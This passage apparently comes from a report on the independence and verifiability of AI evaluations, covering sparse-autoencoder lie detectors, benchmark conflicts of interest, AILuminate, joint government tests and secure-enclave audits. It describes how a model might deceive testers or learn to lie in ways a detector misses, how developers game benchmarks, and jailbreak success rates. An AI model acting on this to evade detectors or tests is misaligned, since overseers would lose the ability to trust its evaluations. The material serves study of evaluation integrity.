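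Even someone with access would have to examine a long chain of choices. A common method starts by recording the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers *x*, while it reads or writes. A program called a sparse autoencoder then tries to rebuild *x* from a small number of recurring patterns, known as features. It learns the features by making the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\beta\sum_i f_i$$

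Here *x̂* is the rebuilt activity and *f* is the strength of each feature, which can't be negative. The left-hand term penalises inaccurate copies, and the right-hand term penalises using many features at once. The builder chooses β and the total number of features, and different choices can split one idea across several features or combine several ideas in one feature.

A person or another AI model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and can easily mislabel one in good faith. A feature labeled "deception" might respond to any text about lying, including a detective story. If the feature doesn't activate during a safety test, the model being tested may have been honest, or it may have deceived the tester in a way the feature doesn't detect.

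Two detectors can also agree on every known example and disagree on a new one. Imagine that two of the model's internal numbers are both 0 in every answer known to be honest and both 1 in every known lie. One team builds a lie detector from the first number and a rival team builds one from the second, and both classify every known example correctly. If a new answer then produces a 1 and a 0, the detectors give opposite verdicts. The teams could settle a dispute over a mathematics question by checking the proof, but to settle this one they would need to know whether the model was lying, which is what they built the detectors to find out.

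Some interpretability claims are easier to check because they concern a change in behaviour. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's rate of hallucinations, or false statements, by using interpretability in training. Someone with both versions of the model could test this by asking them ordinary questions, without accepting any of Goodfire's labels. A claim that a model has no hidden intention to deceive cannot be tested this way.

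Goodfire's two lines of work could also interfere with each other. If a developer trains a model to stop setting off a detector, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector wouldn't go off in either case, so a company that uses Goodfire's tools to correct a model should ask someone with a different tool to check the result.

### Comparing the four cases

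| Tool | Stake | When outsiders learned of it | Remedy | Evidence about trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI paid for and owns the core problems | Funding after about six weeks, ownership and access a month later | Held-out problems and fuller disclosure | Complaints from contributors; later scores show no sign of unfair advantage |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI agreed to buy the builder | On the day of the announcement | A promise to stay open and support rivals' models | User numbers from before the deal |
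| Petri | Anthropic built it and sells a model it tests | At launch | Transfer to a nonprofit | Outside use that began before the transfer |
| Goodfire | Anthropic invested; OpenAI considered buying it and now hosts its work | Investment at once, takeover talks through the press | Conflict disclosures and cool-off periods | OpenAI's willingness to give it access |

The case with the most concealment drew the sharpest public complaints. Prompt disclosure may protect trust, but the cases differ in too many other ways to show it. FrontierMath produces public scores that companies advertise, and its contributors felt that Epoch AI had misled them personally. Most Promptfoo users test their own products in private and have less reason to complain publicly about a new owner.

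There is no proof in any of the four cases that a stake changed a result. This is only mildly reassuring, because only FrontierMath has a built-in comparison that might reveal such a change. The other three cases are also recent. Promptfoo's users have had nine months to see whether OpenAI keeps its promise, Petri has had its steward for seven months, and Goodfire's assessment began to attract attention only last month.

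The list also leaves out funders that remain undisclosed, so the four known cases can't show how common undisclosed funding is. FrontierMath is on the list because OpenAI eventually allowed Epoch AI to name it as a funder. If a different company had paid for a benchmark and never allowed disclosure, outsiders would probably still regard the benchmark as independent.

No group of parties chose any of these tools through an open process, so the cases don't show whether one would have worked better. If a selection panel had required declarations of interest, Epoch AI would have had to either get OpenAI's permission to name it as a funder or withdraw FrontierMath. Declarations wouldn't have helped with Promptfoo, because no model company owned it when most of its users chose it. A panel would have needed a rule that reopened the choice when the owner changed.

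## Benchmarks run jointly by competitors or governments

A benchmark that dozens of rivals control together is much harder to take over than a tool owned by one company, such as Promptfoo, which OpenAI bought. Computer and database companies have run such benchmarks since 1988, and chip makers now do the same for AI hardware. Government institutes have also begun to test AI models together, although some have far more control over the tests than others.

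### Database companies and their first shared test

In the early 1980s, companies began to process transactions such as cash-machine withdrawals immediately instead of in batches. Vendors competed over whose system could handle the most transactions per second. Many used TP1, a test developed by IBM that produced inflated speeds because it left out the network and the customers' pauses. Nobody supervised the testing. Shanley (1998) writes in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that vendors felt their competitors' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

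In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, and it required 95% of transactions to finish in under a second and vendors to publish the cost of the whole system, including five years of maintenance. Vendors began to advertise DebitCredit results too, but often dropped the requirements that hurt their scores.

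In August 1988 Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). The council published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in 1989 and then spent several years working out how to enforce it.

| Adopted | Rule | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Vendors publish all their test data | Nobody could see how a vendor had run the test |
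| 1990–91 | Anyone can challenge a result; a technical board investigates and the members vote | Rivals spotted violations but had nowhere to report them |
| 1991 | Advertisements have to represent results fairly; the council can demand retractions or impose fines | Companies exaggerated valid results |
| 1993 | No "benchmark specials", features that mainly raise the score and have no real use | Vendors could follow the rules and still mislead customers |
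| 1993 | Certified auditors approve each result before publication | By the time the council withdrew a result, it had already done damage |

The last two rules followed a dispute over Oracle's database. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley, who worked for the council, concedes that Oracle had a point. The council never ruled on the feature. When the ban on benchmark specials took effect in 1994, Oracle chose not to test the feature against it and withdrew its results, but remained a member of the council. Together, these decisions are good evidence that Oracle accepted the new rules.

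Members controlled the tests, and some used that control to get a test that suited their products. Companies that sold servers or database software wanted a second benchmark that left out the network and the users' terminals. Opponents said it would make systems look too fast and too cheap. The supporters won, and the council published TPC-B in 1990. The first TPC-B result cost $4,167 per transaction per second, compared with $25,500 for the first TPC-A result a year earlier. The year between the results may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who confused the two tests could have been badly misled.

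Vendors outside the council had no such control. The database company Exasol says in *The Who, What, Why and When of the Transaction Processing Performance Council* that it has no influence over the benchmarks because it isn't a member. Outsiders later got an easier way to run the tests themselves. TPC-E, released in 2007, was the council's first test with standardised code that anyone could use for free, according to *Transaction Processing Council Launches TPC-E Benchmark* (Prickett Morgan, 2007).

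### How chip makers compete on MLPerf

MLPerf measures how fast computers train and run AI models. It began in 2018 and led to the founding of MLCommons in 2020. Each test specifies the task, the AI model and the quality the system must reach, so a company can't gain speed by accepting worse answers. According to MLPerf's *Press Releases*, the first tests of running models came from people at chip makers such as Arm, Intel and Nvidia, as well as at General Motors and Harvard.

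MLCommons has charged companies with 500 or more employees $90,000 a year plus $90,000 to join, according to its *Get Involved* page, while academics, individuals and small start-ups can join for free. Companies on US trade blacklists can become members but can take part only in open projects. MLCommons lists voting rights as a benefit of membership for large companies, whereas ANSI's rules for US standards bodies don't allow votes to depend on membership.

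MLCommons' *Join Our Community* says that members can submit results and take part in reviewing them. Engineers at Nvidia and AMD can therefore look for faults in each other's entries before publication, and they have both the skill to recognise a trick and a reason to report it.

Chip makers keep entering benchmark rounds even though they don't win every test. HardverFokusz's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that in September AMD led on a test using the model DeepSeek R1, while Nvidia led on one using GPT-OSS 120B. Intel also entered a graphics chip and the only standalone CPU in the round. A company's willingness to publish its results next to a faster rival's is better evidence that it accepts the test than a winner's praise is.

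The review checks results more thoroughly than it checks companies' claims about them. AMD's winning cluster on DeepSeek R1 had 512 chips, while Nvidia entered its GB300 and GB200 chips in groups of 288, so first place doesn't show whose chips are faster. In November, Nvidia announced that it had swept every test in the latest training round and was the only company with results on all of them (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). Its rivals had therefore skipped some of the tests it won. In *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Schilling (2026) described Google as keeping pace.

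It is also still hard to judge whether tuning helps customers. Nvidia's software changes made its systems up to 1.6 times as fast as in the previous round of inference tests, but customers benefit only if the changes also speed up their own work. The TPC's ban on benchmark specials is meant to separate changes that do this from changes that only improve test results.

### Who designed and paid for AILuminate

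MLCommons used the same cooperative approach for AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often chatbots give unacceptable answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft were founding participants in the working group, according to Maginative's *MLCommons Forms Working Group to Develop AI Safety Benchmarks*. Google, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm provided the initial funding, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. The group's co-chair, Peter Mattson, is a senior engineer at Google and the president of MLCommons.

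The leading AI companies had unequal roles by the time the group described the first full version of the test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Google, Meta and Nvidia but none from Anthropic or OpenAI, although its acknowledgements thank an OpenAI employee for feedback. MLCommons still graded all four leading vendors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, two of which had helped pay for the test and write it. Sponsors could also choose to have their systems included.

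It is harder to tell here than with MLPerf whether companies accept the benchmark, because chip makers choose to enter MLPerf, whereas MLCommons picked the four AI companies for their public importance. The inclusion of Anthropic and OpenAI in the results is therefore not evidence that they accept their grades.

Anyone could join the working group, which made design decisions by consensus. Contractors made most business and infrastructure decisions. In *Our Five Key Principles*, MLCommons says it prefers "grudging consensus" to 51/49 votes. Consensus protects a minority better than a simple majority vote, but it risks the kind of delay that slowed the Internet's standards committees.

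MLCommons chose the suppliers of the test questions through a small open competition. More than 25 candidates came forward, six made full proposals, and six MLCommons members scored them on five criteria. Another member ran the process without scoring anyone. Three suppliers then wrote most of the questions, and their contracts barred them from selling those questions to anyone else. But the benchmark as a whole never went through a public comment period, which Ghosh and colleagues list among its limitations.

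### What AILuminate keeps secret

AILuminate has 24,000 questions in English. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for official grading. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, however, MLCommons has to send the secret questions there, and the developer could record them. MLCommons keeps reserve questions that it can swap in.

A group of AI models judges the answers, which makes it less likely that one judge will favour its own developer's products. Ghosh and colleagues considered safety models from Meta, Google and Nvidia, but MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it chose or how it combines their judgements. A company that knew could build those models into its chatbot and get a perfect grade without being perfectly safe. However, the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking for the favouritism that Awuni and colleagues measured in other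 automated judges.

MLCommons's rules against gaming resemble the TPC's. Companies may not train a chatbot to refuse the tested topics just to improve its grade, and the system they advertise has to match the one MLCommons tested. The second rule would have prohibited what Meta did on Chatbot Arena, where it entered a special version of Llama 4. MLCommons can permanently ban a system for violations.

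The grades are uncertain. The judges wrongly mark safe answers as unsafe much more often than the reverse, and the margin of error can cover more than one grade. A company with a lower grade than its rival might therefore have an equally safe product.

### What rivals have no reason to challenge

Companies can bring more expertise and money to a shared test than most outsiders can. Vendors spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, to run a TPC benchmark. They also complained about each other's results as soon as the first ones appeared. Companies that cooperate on a test can also criticize their own work. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the builders of AILuminate's earlier version listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety, and how more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to fix them.

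Competitors who police each other protect the ranking of their products better than the accuracy of the scores. The best TPC-A speed was about 110 times the first one, but Shanley says that real performance hadn't improved that much, and that part of the gain came from vendors learning from each other how to run the test. Oracle's special feature threatened its rivals, whereas a trick that every vendor used would have hurt only customers who took the scores literally. The council had also relaxed DebitCredit's speed requirement, from 95% of transactions within one second to 90% within two. This may have been sensible, but it made the test easier for every vendor. The council did tighten other requirements.

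The absolute level of performance matters more in AI safety, because a regulator needs to know whether a model is safe enough, not only whether it is safer than its rivals. MLCommons sets most of AILuminate's grades by comparing each system's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system, based on the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference gives unacceptable answers 2% of the time, a system at 1% or less gets "Very Good", one between 1% and 3% gets "Good", and one at 6% or more gets "Poor". If every system, including the reference, gave unacceptable answers twice as often, these grades would stay the same. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is 0.1%, and no system reached it.

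Other choices make the test easier for every company. A chatbot can give wrong medical advice and still pass if it adds a disclaimer. The test also leaves out expert attackers who adapt their questions to a particular model. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of such attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

MLCommons has since built a separate test of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. None of the 39 systems in the draft results scored above "Good" on security. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, as it does for all unfinished benchmarks, and says the judges' error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Those are reasonable grounds for caution, but anonymity also suits every company on the list, so no member has much reason to argue for naming the systems.

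This suggests giving companies different jobs from the people who bear the risk, though it doesn't show that companies agreed to make the tests easy. Rival companies are well placed to catch each other cheating, while customers, governments and insurers have more reason to insist on a demanding pass mark.

Mutual policing also depends on which rivals take part. The Artificial Analysis (2026) Cyber Index Alliance, launched in September, combines benchmarks from its partners and other open tests to measure how well AI agents find and fix security flaws. Its launch partners were Collinear AI, IBM, Nvidia and Vercel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the most to lose from a biased test, were not among them and would have to challenge it from outside.

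### Governments that test models together

Government institutes have no AI models to sell, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. The international network that wrote the guidance on choosing benchmarks has published three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, tested AI agents.

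*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each of the ten members did. It distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and what counts as harm. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models that the test needs. An institute can have one without the other. For example, an institute that contributes questions has some say in a test's design, but can't run the test again without access to the models. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, so the table covers the two later exercises.

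| Institute | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Translated and analysed |
| Australia | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
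| South Korea | Translated and analysed | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Helped with analysis | Ran models |
| Kenya | Labelled and analysed answers | Designed new parts |
| Canada | Translated and analysed | Translated and analysed |
| United States | Helped with analysis | Did not take part |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya took on more of the design over time without gaining more control over the infrastructure. In the language exercise, Kenyan staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore wrote the labelling guide and ran the tests on its own platform. In the agent exercise, Kenya built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran and scored within its own framework. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

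Money alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Canada is rich and has no record of running models either. In the agent exercise, the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed, the opposite of Kenya's role. We can't tell from the reports whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or agreed to specialise. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

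Control over scoring matters because the automated judges made mistakes. In the agent exercise, their verdicts differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the tools. The earlier exercise fits this pattern less well, because its judge's verdicts differed from people's most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan co-led the exercise and ran its own tests. A shortage of good data or a difficult language could cause errors even where an institute has substantial control.

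The less powerful members seem to have accepted the results, at least publicly. Kenyan staff co-authored the reports on both exercises, and Kenya took on more work in the second. However, these exercises aimed to improve testing methods, and no institute had a product at stake. A joint test that kept a country's leading AI company out of foreign markets would strain the arrangement much more.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring, and get its own access to models and computing power. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and reuse the tools they helped build. This is not always expensive. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation in the same study, designed and ran its own speech-recognition evaluation with about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. Testing the largest AI models would cost more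 and require their developers' cooperation.

Companies can also repeat some shared tests but not others. Vendors run TPC and MLPerf tests on their own machines, so a company that doubts a rival's method can often try it. AILuminate's official grades, however, depend on secret questions and secret judges, so Anthropic could rejoin the debate over what counts as a harmful answer and still be unable to repeat the test that produced its grade.

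## Tests of technology that lets rivals check a tool

A company that can't repeat AILuminate's official test could still ask for evidence that MLCommons ran it honestly. Such evidence ranges from published code to statements signed by a computer chip. Each kind reduces how much a rival has to take on trust, but none removes the need for trust entirely.

### Open code, transcripts and reruns

Reading the code is the easiest check. Anyone can read the code behind the *State of Evaluation Study* (2025), in which the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, tested 11 leading models on 16 benchmarks. But a rival also needs to know which version of the code produced a score. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, publishes a fingerprint of each version, using a hash function like those in NIST's SHA-3 contest. Changing a single comma in the code would change the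 fingerprint completely.

Transcripts, which record what a model did during a test, can expose mistakes that don't show up in a score. If an agent scored zero because its internet connection failed, the transcript would show the error. The UK AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript. A builder could still publish only the transcripts that suit it, so a suspicious rival would want to run the test itself.

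A rival's rerun will rarely match the original score exactly. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, gave one model the same 150 mathematics problems ten times without changing anything, and the scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. With that much variation, two honest runs would differ by more than about 4.6 points one time in twenty. If each side averaged ten runs, that margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. The parties should agree on a margin before the rerun, because afterwards each will prefer the one that favours its case. They should also compare the answers problem by problem. In Arnob's test, 22% of pairs of runs differed by at least three points, but this kind of comparison correctly showed no real change in any of them.

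A rerun is most convincing when done by someone who wanted a different result. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models, but might resist jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models. The praise did little harm to US interests, since it compared GLM-5.2 only with Chinese competitors. The criticism would be stronger evidence if a Chinese laboratory had repeated the test and got the same result. Anyone can download the model, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the test if it had CAISI's questions.

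### Who should hold the hidden questions

A benchmark's builder can check for cheating by dividing the questions at random, publishing one part, holding out the other, and comparing a model's scores on the two. If a model scores 85% on the published part and 70% on the held-out part, its developer has probably trained it on the published questions or tuned it to them. Both parts have to be large. For a model that gets about 75% right, each part needs about 580 questions to keep the probability of a five-point gap arising by chance below one in twenty. FrontierMath has 50 held-out problems, so it could reveal only a much bigger advantage.

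Builders can also protect questions that they publish. MedPhysBench includes a "canary string", a unique line of text, in every item so that developers can filter the items out of their training data. *BetterBench* also accepts encrypted test files with a public key. Most programs that collect text from the web won't open these files. Both methods keep developers from training on the questions by accident, but they don't stop a developer that wants to cheat.

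If a model company holds the hidden questions, it can train on them. If two rival companies each write half and test the other's model, each has a reason to write unfairly hard questions. A neutral steward avoids both problems but, like MLCommons, it still has to send its questions to companies that run their models only on their own servers.

Some providers promise "zero data retention", meaning that they won't keep what customers send. But customers have no evidence that the software enforces this promise, as Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests covered by zero data retention. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' need for secrecy gets too little attention, and that people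 can't fully trust evaluators' results without that secrecy.

### Committing to the questions in advance

Even a neutral steward could swap questions after seeing the scores. To rule this out, it can publish a fingerprint of the questions before anyone takes the test:

$$c=H(r\,\|\,Q)$$

Here *Q* is the full set of questions and marking rules, *r* is a long random number, the bars mean the two are joined, and *H* is the hash function. The steward publishes *c* and keeps *Q* and *r* secret. Later it shows both to an auditor, who recomputes *c*. The random number prevents outsiders from checking guesses at *Q* against *c*.

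*TRUCE* (2024) describes another trick that this can prevent, in which a benchmark's owner shows an auditor a good set of questions and then tests the models on a bad set. If the auditor and the model's owner both have *c*, the benchmark's owner can be made to prove that it used the same set both times.

The builder should commit in advance to more than the questions, and could also fix their number, the scoring rule and the models it will test. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for forecasts, in which the forecaster fixes the date, the number of predictions and the rule for judging success. Without a fixed number, a forecaster could keep adding predictions until one came true, which would prove nothing.

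MedPhysBench is a working example. Its builders published a fingerprint for 1,200 hidden items, and the fingerprints of the software fix the wording and the grader. The software generates the items from a secret key, so if the items leak, the builders can make another set with a new key.

But rivals can't tell from a commitment what a builder did before making it. Suppose a company used this method to compare its own model with a rival's, and each model had a 70% chance of answering any item correctly. By trying 100 keys and keeping the best, the company could expect to find a test on which its model led by about 4.7 points. To prevent this, it could commit to a secret number, then combine that number with the result of a later public lottery to make the key. Nobody could then choose the questions, and outsiders still couldn't predict them.

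In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) suggests publishing the questions but only fingerprints (cryptographic hashes) of the answers, so that people can test models on dangerous subjects without circulating the solutions. This works badly for short answers, because a computer can quickly try every plausible one, such as each of 100,000 chemicals, unless the fingerprints are deliberately made slow to compute. Answers must also be worded exactly, because "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" have different fingerprints.

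### How a secure enclave proves what ran

Commitments don't stop a model's owner from reading the questions when they reach the model. Zero-knowledge proofs solve a related problem: they can show that a model earned a score without revealing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. But *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls these proofs prohibitive and describes secure enclaves as a more efficient alternative.

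A secure enclave is a sealed area of hardware that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read its contents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave can also prove which software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. As each layer of software loads, the system records that layer's fingerprint, and the chip signs the resulting list. Users compare this signed list, called an attestation, with the software they agreed to, and send their data only if everything matches.

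Unless users know what software the fingerprints belong to, they can tell only that some fixed program ran. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same fingerprint.

An attestation also covers only what the system measures. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case the system loaded settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run other code. Finding such faults takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, another enclave system.

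### What an attested test costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working prototype that runs an AI test inside an enclave. The auditor loads the encrypted questions and test code, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave publishes one overall result, with an attestation that links it to fingerprints of the questions, code and model. A second enclave can later prove to users that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which would expose a switch like Meta's on Chatbot Arena.

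Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, and it took about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. The paper's summary gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but that compares the ordinary cores with the graphics chip, both without an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

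Graphics chips with built-in enclaves avoid most of this slowdown. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that the enclave added less than 1% to response times for a medium-sized model with long inputs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, put the usual overhead at 5–7% in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026).

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also describes a test in which the think tank Pour Demain used eight chips to run an interpretability tool on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The overhead rose to 33–38%, mainly because the tool forced the processor and the graphics chips to exchange many more encrypted messages. That overhead may be acceptable for examining internal activity that companies won't release. But according to the paper, only the hardware is ready.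 Someone still has to build and test the software that would let evaluators study a model without extracting its secrets.

In Schnabl and colleagues' version, everyone has to trust Amazon, which supplies the enclave. The researchers suggest repeating a test on several makes of enclave, though this protects the result better than it protects the model and the questions. If three makes each had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, all three would be compromised in only one case in 8,000. But in 14% of cases at least one would be, and it could leak the model or the questions.

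### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small trial in 2024, the first between an AI company and a government. Anthropic and the UK institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of biology data. The process took 28 minutes, but moving data and computing took only 71 seconds. Preparing and approving the work took the rest.

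In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a test with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested it with AILuminate questions that no model had ever processed. The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out in their November report has six main steps:

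1. The two sides agree on the evaluation, and the evaluator writes its code using a mock model or a standard interface.
2. One side starts an enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
3. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
4. The model's owner uploads the encrypted weights, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run. Either can hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which can't send data out.
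6. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

AVERI's staff then marked Gemini's answers to questions on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore. The AVERI test used a single Nvidia H100 chip. Trask and colleagues don't report how many questions they used, what Gemini scored or what the test cost. Their figure for the computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from Nvidia rather than their own measurements.

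AVERI still had to trust several things that it couldn't fully check.

| What AVERI had to trust | Why |
|---|---|
| The chip makers | Their keys support the attestation, and the processor's lowest layers of software are closed |
| Google's model software | Replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it |
| Google's operating system for the enclave | The source code is open, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because the process uses private signing keys |
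| Google's verification service | It signs and verifies the attestation |
| Google's data centre | The cloud provider has to protect the hardware from physical attack, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes |

Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against the user. That is less reassuring here than with a neutral cloud provider, because Google also owned the model. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation. Google could also use another company's cloud, but it would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights.

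AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Half of the report's 30 authors work at Google, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the early funders of the software that coordinated the test. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can complete such a test, but much weaker evidence that the system would defeat a determined attacker. For now, the system's main benefit is probably preventing accidental leaks, since the questions don't pass through the ordinary systems from which they might get into training data.

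The procedure also doesn't verify that the Gemini model customers use has the tested weights. AVERI could look for differences by giving both versions the same public questions, or Google could adopt the second enclave from *Attestable Audits*.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now slow such evaluations more than computing does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in place.

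### Using the same hardware between rival states

A government might want to verify a rival's tests before both countries release powerful models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that enclaves could run code that both governments had approved, without revealing either side's secrets. But the paper warns that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state. A government could take chips apart in its own laboratories, and it might suspect a foreign manufacturer of building in a back door.

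In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

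One advantage of separate devices is that both sides could inspect them before installing them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that a component outside the AI chip might avoid slowing the chip down. Baker and colleagues also suggest small computing centres that the two states could guard together. Rival companies could likewise guard a single room of machines together, which might be easier than agreeing on whose cloud to trust.

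### An honest run of the wrong test

Suppose a test for deception consists of 500 questions about bluffing in card games. Its builder could commit to the questions in advance, run them in a flawless enclave and let every rival verify the attestation. The score would be genuine but would provide almost no evidence about whether the model would lie to its developers.

Honest execution and valid measurement need separate evidence. If there is a 20% chance that a builder ran its test dishonestly and an independent 40% chance that the test measures the wrong thing, the score has a 48% chance of being both honest and relevant. A secure enclave that guaranteed honest execution would raise that to 60%. Halving the chance that the test measures the wrong thing would raise it to 64%, even without an enclave.

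Researchers who work on verification acknowledge this limitation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls the choice of dataset fundamental to knowing what a model's performance shows. Baker and colleagues write that even when a score is verified to be below an agreed limit, a separate analysis is needed to determine whether that limit addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart think that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if the hardware works, because the science of evaluation is immature. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a testing pilot in Singapore, lists "Test what matters" as a lesson and warns readers not to expect test data to be fit for purpose.

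If an automated judge favours models from its own family, an enclave will still run it as written and sign the result. If the questions are secret, the auditor in *TRUCE*'s scheme could at least look for obvious faults.

In the Gemini pilot, the enclave hid AILuminate's questions from Google, but it couldn't remove Google's influence on the benchmark. MLCommons' working groups, which Google had helped fund and lead, had already decided which answers count as unacceptable. AVERI's representatives took part as well. Outsiders could check whether the standard is too lenient by marking a sample of answers by their own criteria.

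Enclaves could also make it easier to try tools on models with planted flaws, because a developer could let several builders test such a model without releasing its weights.
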